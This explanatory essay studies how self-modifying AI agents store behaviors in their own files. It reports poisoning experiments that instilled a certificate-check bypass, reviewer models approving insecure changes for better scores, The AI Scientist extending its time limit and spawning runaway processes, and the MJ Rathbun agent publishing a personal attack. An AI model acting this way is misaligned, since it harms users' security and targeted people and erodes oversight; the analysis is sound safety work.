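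Better training would also help with the workflow, though less than a developer might expect. If a retrained model complied with 1% of malware requests in a single attempt, a workflow that makes three attempts and discards refusals would comply with about 3%, under the same assumptions as before. That is far below the 94% of requests that the evolved workflow did not refuse, but three times the rate the developer would measure by testing the model alone.

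In one experiment, the same self-written file made four models safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then tested the file rewritten by an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 with that model and three others, against 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one each for the other two models. Many popular posts on Moltbook were about security, which may be why the agent had added cautious instructions.

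The numbers are small, but they suggest that one model's self-written instructions can change how other models behave. A retrained model is usually more like its predecessor than these four models are like one another, so it might well respond to the old instructions too, unless it was specifically trained to ignore them.

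## Finding and removing a behavior in the scaffold

To correct a behavior that comes from an agent's files, someone has to find the responsible file and make sure the behavior doesn't return. The compiler Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), is a well-known warning that a removed behavior can return.

### A compiler that restored its own flaw

A compiler translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so each version translated the source code of the next.

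Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. The compiler did not yet recognize `\v`, the code for a vertical tab (character 11). He put the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. He could then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler supplied the number, and after that only the binary recorded that `\v` means 11.

He then used the same method for a flaw with two parts. One part detected the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled program accept an extra password. The other detected the source of the compiler and inserted both parts into the new binary. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both parts from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler with the installed binary would get the flaw again and could not find it by reading the source. Thompson concluded that you can't trust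 code you did not totally create yourself.

A self-modifying agent resembles this compiler because each version produces the next. A flaw can therefore pass to later versions even if everything the developer supplies from then on is clean.

The comparison fails in other ways. Thompson's flaw contained code that copied it exactly every time. A bad instruction in an agent's files usually has no such code. It stays because later edits don't change it, and its effect depends on the model that reads it. Anyone who opens the file can also see the instruction, while Thompson's source looked clean. A developer who has kept the initial scaffold can start again from it, but a programmer whose only compiler was Thompson's could not remove the flaw by recompiling from clean source.

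### Insecure habits in three self-modifying agents

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno tested DGM, SICA and Hyperagents, three systems that rewrite their own scaffolds. They had the systems improve themselves on misleading test tasks while the models' weights stayed fixed. The tasks led some agents to store an insecure practice of turning off certificate checking in any code that fetches a web address. Certificates let a program confirm that it has reached the real site, so without the check an attacker on the network can read or alter the traffic.

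The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which turning off the check had no benefit.

| System | Model | What the agent stored | Solutions with the flaw, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | A tool with the flaw on by default, in one of two runs | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | A tool that always adds the flaw | 30/30, 30/30 |
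| DGM (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools that are safe by default | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | An instruction | 30/30, 30/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An instruction | 30/30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An instruction | 30/30, 30/30 |

Agents that had evolved on clean versions of the tasks left the check on in every solution.

The habit also appeared in five unrelated tasks, such as installing a software package or fetching a user's picture, where the web connection was only a small step. The seven affected agents turned off the check in 101 of 105 solutions when the task mentioned a secure connection, and in 92 of 105 when it only gave the address. The initial agents never turned it off. One affected Hyperagents agent turned off the check in a function named `secure_fetch`.

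The attack often failed, however. In preliminary runs, the original DGM never stored a tool of this kind. Its self-modification prompt calls for general improvements and discourages changes that suit only particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno removed that advice and encouraged tools that generate reusable code. They describe the change as substantial, and an attacker who controls only the test tasks could not make it. Their DGM results therefore show what DGM might do with a less cautious prompt. The attacks on SICA and Hyperagents needed no such change.

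The results also varied by model. gpt-oss-120b wrote a flawed tool in one DGM run but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 avoided unsafe defaults in DGM but stored the habit in the other two systems. DGM stored the habit as a tool and the others stored it as an instruction, but the three scaffolds differ in so many other ways that the cause is unclear. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

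Other insecure habits were harder to instill. Three of the five kinds the researchers first considered failed in preliminary tests. A fourth, a hidden way to obtain a whole collection of records, appeared in 12 of 30 solutions from one DGM run and in none from the other runs they tested. Two habits they added later had partial success. Agents skipped the signature check on login tokens in 43 of 48 solutions with DGM, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA. They loaded configuration files with too few safeguards in all 30 solutions with DGM, 23 of 30 with Hyperagents and 9 of 30 with SICA, although Hyperagents and SICA used a less dangerous method than DGM. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

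### What further self-modification removed

To test whether the certificate habit would disappear without the misleading tasks, Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent from each system and let it keep modifying itself. DGM ran for ten more generations, Hyperagents for five and SICA for four. The table shows how many of 30 ordinary solutions had the flaw afterwards.

| Tasks during further self-modification | DGM (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
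|---|---|---|---|
| The same misleading tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one added task on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalized the habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had almost no effect. A program that skips the check still works when the site is genuine, so an agent with the habit scored as well as one without it. The security benchmark was no more effective. Its added task gave few cues that it involved a secure connection, so the agent often left the flawed tool or instruction unused and passed about half the time by chance. It therefore had little reason to change the file.

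Only the tasks that penalized the habit worked, and the researchers designed them already knowing about the problem. Even then, the files changed less than the figures suggest. DGM wrote a second tool that produced secure code but kept the flawed one and sometimes used it. SICA changed its instruction to keep the check on unless a task involves certificates not issued by a recognized authority. Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA and Hyperagents both scored 0 out of 30, so a test of behavior alone would not reveal that SICA kept a version of the instruction.

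A conditional instruction may not be safe with every model. In the earlier SICA run with Sonnet 4.5, the stored instruction was to provide a way to turn off the check "when needed", and the agent turned it off in all 30 solutions. Another model might apply SICA's revised instruction just as broadly.

Roesner and Kohno ran every evolved agent with the model it had evolved with, so their results show that behavior can persist through further self-modification, but not whether it survives retraining or a model swap. Testing a model swap would be an easy first step, because they have published their code and logs, and both Qwen3.5-397B and Sonnet 4.5 ran successfully in SICA. Each model could be run in the scaffold that the other developed, on the same 30 attempts. The persistence results also come from only one continuation for each combination, though the difference between 30 and 0 is too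 large for chance to explain easily.

### Restoring an earlier version

A developer cannot write tasks that penalize a problem they have not yet identified. Other ways to correct the scaffold require less advance knowledge, but they differ in which problems they can find.

| Means of correction | In code | In plain-language instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | Finds nothing, but undoes every later change | The same |
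| Reading the changes | Finds flaws that the reader recognizes | Shows the wording, but not how a model will apply it |
| Automated review of skills | Finds known dangerous operations | Finds suspicious instructions, less reliably |
| Verifier with set rules | Rejects code that it cannot prove obeys the rules | Cannot predict what a model will do with the text |

Restoring an earlier version would probably have removed the certificate habit completely, since the initial agents did not have it. But like wiping an agent's files, it would also have removed useful additions. In both SICA runs with Qwen3.5-397B, the bad instruction appeared in the first or second of four generations, and in both Hyperagents runs it appeared in the second or third of five. Restoring the last version without the instruction would have discarded three or four generations of edits each time.

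The developer also has to know which version was the last clean one. If there is a test for the flaw, and the flaw stays once it has appeared, the developer can test the middle version, keep the half that must contain the change, and repeat. Six tests are enough to find the first bad version among 64. Without a test, the developer can only guess how far back to go.

*EvoUndo* (2026) studies a more selective remedy, in which a scaffold change includes enough information to remove it later and restore the relevant earlier state. This could preserve useful edits made after the bad one. It is harder than restoring a whole version because later code may depend on the removed change. For instance, if DGM had written other tools that called its flawed one, deleting the flawed tool would break them.

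Neither kind of restoration repairs the work that the agent has already delivered. Programs that skip the certificate check remain in users' projects. Sun and colleagues showed that agents tend to copy insecure code they find nearby.

### Reading the changes

According to Roesner and Kohno, ordinary software for finding insecure code would easily detect the stored certificate habit, because the agents turned off the certificate check openly. They expect attackers to find less obvious flaws, though these may also be harder to instill.

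SICA already had three reviewers, instances of a model with different prompts, that examined every proposed change before SICA adopted it. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed turning off the check in every case and objected only to the complexity of the change and the lack of tests. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that writes changes called the habit a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers asked for simpler wording, and the instruction remained.

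The researchers then added a reviewer whose only task was to reject changes that weakened security. In the first generation, it approved the change on the grounds that the instruction applied only to test environments, and half of the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks had the flaw. In the next generation, it rejected the change and required the agent to try a normal connection first, and all the solutions were then safe. This was a single run, but it shows that a reviewer can recognize a security problem and still excuse it for a better score. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving the reviewer a veto that the scaffold enforces regardless of the score. They also cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision by simulated people substantially reduced the loss of safety during self-modification.

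Reading a file can also mislead a reviewer about its effect. The unused tool from gpt-oss-120b looked dangerous but did nothing. Sonnet 4.5's wording "when needed" led to the flaw every time, even though it looked reasonable. A reviewer therefore also needs to see how the current model uses the file, and what they observe may no longer hold if the model is replaced.

Plain-language files would be easier to judge if they recorded where they came from. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Matsakis proposes that an agent save the inputs it used and its reasons when it makes a decision that no program can check. An automatic test then confirms that this record exists and that the inputs are accurate. The test cannot evaluate the reasons, but other agents can reconsider them later. When an input changes, the test fails and the agent has to review its decision.

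For a note such as "No need to ask first", the record could show whether the user had said so or the old model had assumed it. Developers could also include the model version among the inputs. An upgrade would then make every old file fail the test and force a review, although the new model might still approve a bad file.

### Automated review of skills

Public skill collections are too large for people to read in full, so developers have built programs to scan them. The simplest look for fixed patterns, such as commands that read passwords. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that such scanners are fast and consistent but cannot tell whether a skill has a legitimate reason for what it does. For example, a deployment skill needs to run commands and use the network, while a skill for formatting documents probably does not.

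Their own scanner combines fixed checks with a small language model. The fixed checks list sensitive operations in every file of the skill, including hidden code and instructions to act without the user's approval. The model reads the skill's main file and infers which abilities its purpose requires. The scanner then compares the operations with those abilities, and the model decides whether the unexpected operations have an innocent explanation.

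Ou and colleagues' scanner achieved F1 scores of 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, and 0.807 on a third made up of skills found in public collections and confirmed by researchers to be malicious. F1 combines the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The scanner took between 19 and 29 seconds per skill. These scores cover code and plain language together, but the paper cites earlier work in which leading scanners did worse on malicious instructions to the agent.

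A scanner that scores well can still raise many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. In one survey that the paper cites, researchers examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Suppose a scanner caught 81% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would raise about 127 correct alarms and 982 false ones, so a person would have to read about nine flagged skills for each malicious one.

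These scanners also look for malice, which isn't usually the problem with files that agents write for themselves. A scanner might well pass the hypothetical release script that skips a failing test, because the script doesn't steal passwords or contact a strange server, and running tests is part of its purpose. The scanners are more likely to flag the note "No need to ask first", since their fixed checks look for instructions to bypass approval.

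*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured flaws in tools that agents had written to block unsafe actions. With DeepSeek or GPT-4o, more than 20% of the new tools on average contained a vulnerability. A separate agent then audited the tools, and the system repaired those with problems. The share of vulnerable tools fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. The true remaining share may be higher, because a language model counted the vulnerable tools and could overlook the same flaws as the auditor.

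An audit can also fail because it examines the wrong evidence. *DoppelVet* (2026) studies changes that a system's own checks cannot tell apart but that affect safety differently. For example, two versions of a tool for copying settings might both pass a test on an empty folder, while one would delete unrelated files from a full folder. Before the agent stores a proposed change, DoppelVet constructs an alternative that the existing check cannot distinguish from it, runs both from the same starting point and compares the results. With nine different models as the verifier, this method detected more harmful changes than judging each change by itself. Its benchmark covers programs and plain-language memories. Because DoppelVet compares what an agent does and not just what a file contains, it can reveal the effect of a memory that looks harmless, but only for the model and tasks tested.

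### Admitting only code that obeys set rules

A stricter approach is to load new code only after a program has proved that the code obeys certain rules. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, December 1, 2026) introduced such a scaffold, called ext. The agent writes policies that control its own execution, such as when to shorten the conversation history. Before ext loads a policy, a verifier has to prove that it satisfies the specified rules. This is much less demanding than a Gödel machine, which has to prove that a change is useful.

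The name in the title refers to a Linux feature that lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Keel* (2026) explains that Linux's verifier first checks that such a program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. These guarantees are valuable, but a program can satisfy both and still delete the wrong folder, because what a verifier can find depends on the rules people give it.

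The control code in the earlier example answers "yes" for the user. If the rules barred policies from answering questions meant for the user, a verifier could reject that code before it ran, whatever the model's weights. Without such a rule, the code might pass. A scheduled script in the operating system could bypass the check entirely, because ext would not be the program that loads it.

For a skill written in plain language, the verifier could confirm properties of the file, such as its length or who approved it, but could not prove that a model using it will ask before deleting files.

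In the demonstration of ext, Claude Opus 5.5 tries to build a social-media server with limited context, once in ordinary Claude Code and once with ext. The demonstration tests whether shortening the history at better times lets the agent finish the job. It does not measure how many harmful policies the verifier would stop, so it provides no detection rate to compare with the skill scanners' rates.

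The verifier has to be correct, and the agent must not be able to edit it or its rules. *Keel* reports that a proof checker built to extend Linux's verifier relied on some invalid mathematical rules. The replacement checker has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For an agent's scaffold, the harder problem may be writing rules that cover the behavior people care about.

Rules that apply to the agent's actions can also limit the effect of plain-language files. *EvoUndo* describes a system called AARM that intercepts each action and checks it against set policies before the agent can carry it out. A policy that forbids deletion without approval could block the deletion whether an old note or the new model caused it. The same policy would not stop the certificate habit, because saving a program file is an ordinary action for a coding agent. To catch that habit, the system would also have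 to inspect the code in the file.

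## Cases observed outside planned experiments

Agents have also changed code and instructions while people were using them for other work. Nobody designed these cases to provoke self-modification, so they are less artificial than the experiments. But they lack comparison runs of the same agent with different weights or files, and some of the logs are missing.

### The AI Scientist's time limits

The AI Scientist is a system for automating machine-learning research, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how it runs experiments:

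1. A person supplies a template, a short working program that might train a small language model on Shakespeare.
2. The system's model proposes an idea and plans experiments to test it.
3. A coding assistant called Aider, which uses the same kind of language model, edits the template's experiment file, and the system runs it.
4. If the run fails or takes too long, the system returns the error to Aider, which can change the code and try again up to four times.
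5. After a successful run, Aider takes notes and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.

The system then writes a paper about the results. It could produce hundreds of papers in a week. Some of its edits surprised the researchers. In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that launched the same file again, and the Python processes multiplied until someone stopped them by hand. In another, the code saved a checkpoint (a copy of the network in training) after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

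A later account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that one edit raised the time limit from two hours to four, and describes the episode as a system breaking out of its constraints. It refers to a controlled sandbox, whereas the researchers wrote in 2024 that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little isolated its code from the rest of the computer.

Sakana released the system's code, and a reader who compared it with the published screenshots came to a less dramatic conclusion. The released version has two relevant files:

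```
experiment.py            trains the network; Aider edits this file
perform_experiments.py   runs experiment.py and stops it if it takes too long
```

The second file belongs to the scaffold, and Aider apparently had no way to edit it. The screenshot shows a change to a time limit in the first file, which the system had asked Aider to edit. The released templates measure running time the same way but contain no limit, so the edited limit probably came from an earlier version of a template. If so, the system did not rewrite the program that ran it, unlike DGM, which did so when it removed the markers from its own log.

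The released prompts also contained no instruction to leave the time limit alone. The model had received a timeout report and a request for a fix. Raising the limit is a poor fix, but a model could do it without any wish to escape supervision. The relaunched file may have a similar explanation. The prompt gave the command that would run the experiment and required the proposed change to use that command's format, which a model could easily misread as a request to put the command into the file.

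This explanation fits the released code well, but it is a reconstruction, because the released logs do not include the runs in the screenshots and the earlier prompts may have been different. A misunderstanding can do as much damage as deliberate evasion, since someone had to stop the runaway processes in either case.

### Could the edit outlast one run?

How long an edit to the time limit could last depends on where the limit is set. An edit to the experiment file could affect the remaining experiments on the same idea, because Aider keeps working on that file. The next idea starts from the template, so the edit is lost unless someone copies it into the template. An edit to the program that runs the experiments would apply to every later idea, whichever model proposed it.

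A mistake in one of the templates supports this reading. Lu and colleagues forgot to create the results folder, and every run that produced a paper encountered the error and fixed it. If fixes had passed from one idea to the next, later runs would have started with the folder in place.

The system keeps an archive of its ideas and their review scores, which can influence what it proposes next. A longer time limit in an old experiment file would reach a new experiment through that archive only if the model read about the change there and made it again.

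The runaway processes depended less on the model than the edited limit did. The file restarted itself without calling the model, so replacing the model would not have stopped them. Nearly a terabyte of checkpoints would also have stayed on the disk until someone deleted it, although stored data is not a continuing behavior.

In the 2026 version, experiment code persists somewhat longer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026, *Nature*) describes a mode in which the system writes its own starting program and then tries many variants in four stages. The best variant from each stage becomes the starting point for the next, so an extended time limit could pass from stage to stage. The longer limit might also help a variant be selected, since a network often improves with longer training. This is an inference from the design, not an observed case, and the selected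 code is still the experiment rather than the scaffold around it.

### MJ Rathbun and its SOUL.md

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own machines. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an account by an OpenClaw user, describes OpenClaw as a set of prompts, a connection to the user's tools and services, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. The prompts are in seven text files, including one for long-term memory and a soul file, SOUL.md, that describes the agent's character.

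According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), the agent proposed a change on February 10 that it said would make part of matplotlib 36% faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. Within about 40 minutes, the agent had published a blog post accusing him of insecurity and gatekeeping and linked to it from the discussion of its proposal. It later apologized in that discussion.

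According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and provided a copy of SOUL.md. Shambaugh published the text in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The file contains instructions to hold strong opinions, keep answers short and push back when people or other AI systems try to intimidate the agent. It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and its "Only Real Rule" begins with an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that the file is ordinary and has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

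SOUL.md also ends with an invitation to the agent: "This file is yours to evolve." The agent could therefore have written some of the instructions it was following. The origin of most lines is uncertain:

| Part of SOUL.md | Evidence about who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Permission to update the file | OpenClaw's default file also contains instructions to self-modify |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The grammar suggests a person |
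| "Don't stand down" | The operator does not know when it appeared or changed |
| "Champion Free Speech" | The operator does not know this either, but the misspelling "ammendment" in the same line suggests a person |
| Other fluent, polished lines | Many resemble a language model's style, but some may come from the default file |

The operator could not say which model had added or changed some of these lines. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that some of the changes began there. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent's rewriting of its own instructions on Moltbook made four models more cautious, so time on that network does not always change a file in the same direction.

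The file also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change to it, so if the agent had complied, the operator should have heard about any edits it made. The agent may have skipped the notice, the operator may have missed it, or the operator may have written the lines and forgotten. An old copy of the file would help settle this. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward.

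### What the operator said

According to the operator, the agent was a social experiment to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. They also had it create scheduled reminders to check for messages and look for new projects, and left it to manage them. The reminders were artifacts too, and would have kept triggering the agent whichever model it used.

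Most of the operator's messages were only a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, although one sentence of the statement, apparently missing a "not", reads as though the operator did tell the agent what to say. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

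The operator also switched between several models from several companies so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. If this is true, the agent's model changed repeatedly while SOUL.md, the reminders and the blog could stay in place. The controlled studies of inherited histories found that a new model can pick up its predecessor's habits, but here the sequence of models is unknown. Shambaugh has no logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub, the site where it proposed its changes, so outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the attack.

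The arrangement also limited what any model developer could do. If one company had retrained its model to avoid personal attacks, the agent could still have used another company's model with the same SOUL.md. The operator could edit the file or stop the agent. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive.

### Records and inferences

The evidence for different parts of the story varies a great deal:

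| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent's account proposed the change and linked to the attack | Public GitHub and blog records |
| The account was active for 59 hours, day and night | GitHub activity data |
| SOUL.md contained the published text | A copy from the operator and a nearly matching copy in one of the agent's own posts |
| The agent used several companies' models | The operator's statement |
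| The operator neither ordered nor read the attack | The operator's statement, with some indirect support |
| The agent rewrote parts of SOUL.md | Inference from its instructions and writing style |
| SOUL.md led to the attack | Inference from its contents |

The activity data are stronger evidence than the operator's statement. Shambaugh found that the agent acted at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. A person could hardly have kept this up alone, but someone could have sent the agent an instruction at any point. The two copies of SOUL.md support each other less than they seem to, because the operator could have supplied both. The agent's copy also lacked the last several lines.

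The agent's own explanations do not help much. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But the same comment could be read to mean that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%. The 75% covers both a combative file written by the operator and one that the agent had gradually changed, and he thinks the truth probably lies between the two. The chance that the agent's own edits caused the attack must therefore be lower than 75%, because the agent would also have to have written the relevant lines, and those lines would have to have made a difference.

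### Claude Code

Models also write parts of the scaffolds that companies sell. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, estimated in a May 2025 interview that Claude had written about 80% of the tool's code, and stressed that people reviewed a lot of it. In December 2025, he said that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to the tool over the previous thirty days.

A new Anthropic model can run inside a program that earlier models largely wrote. As with other control code, retraining the model would not fix a fault in that program. An engineer, or a model working for one, would have to find the fault and change the code.

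This arrangement differs from self-modification in DGM or MJ Rathbun's case. Engineers request changes to the product and decide what to release, and the copy on a user's machine does not redesign its own control code after each task. The same company controls the weights and the product's code, so it can test a new model with the existing program before releasing the two together. Version control records each change to the code, which can help engineers trace a fault to the edit that introduced it. MJ Rathbun's operator had no comparable record of changes to SOUL.md.

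A model can write most of the code without making most of the decisions, since an engineer can specify a function precisely and have Claude write every line. Cherny's figures show that model-written code is normal in a widely used scaffold, but they don't measure whether the code carried any unwanted behavior. They also come from a company employee describing his own product. The amount of review matters less than whether the reviewers notice the relevant fault.

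### Weights or files?

These cases show that some agents outside planned experiments write code with unintended effects, and some act under instructions they are free to rewrite. Claude Code shows that model-written scaffold code can be an ordinary part of a commercial product. The cases cannot show how common the problems are. Lu and colleagues report the relaunched file and the excessive checkpoints from one run each, and the time-limit edits only from "some cases". MJ Rathbun became known because of its attack, and people rarely publicize an agent that quietly accepts a rejection.

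It is also hard to tell which part of the behavior came from the weights. Lu and colleagues tested The AI Scientist with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but do not identify the model responsible in their account of the incidents. A different model might have made the code faster, as might the original model with a clearer prompt. In MJ Rathbun's case, the instruction "Don't stand down" could have prompted the attack, but the model might have done the same with OpenClaw's default file. The agent's memory or an unpublished message from the operator could have mattered more than the instruction or the model.

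Researchers could test the published SOUL.md with several models in a simulated software project. Each model would propose the same change, receive the same rejection, and have access to a blog that only the researchers could see. Repeating the test with the default file, and then with the published file minus the disputed lines, would show how much the file changes each model's rate of personal attacks. The simulation should use a different project and different names, because newer models may have been trained on accounts of the original incident. The results still could not establish what happened in February, since the agent's memory and the model it was using are unknown.

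A similar test for The AI Scientist would change only the prompt, not the model or template. One version would give the original instructions, and another would state that the time limit is not part of the experiment and must stay at two hours. If the edits stopped, the wording of the prompt would be a likely cause. If they continued, the researchers could repeat the test with other models, provided the ones from 2024 were still available for comparison.
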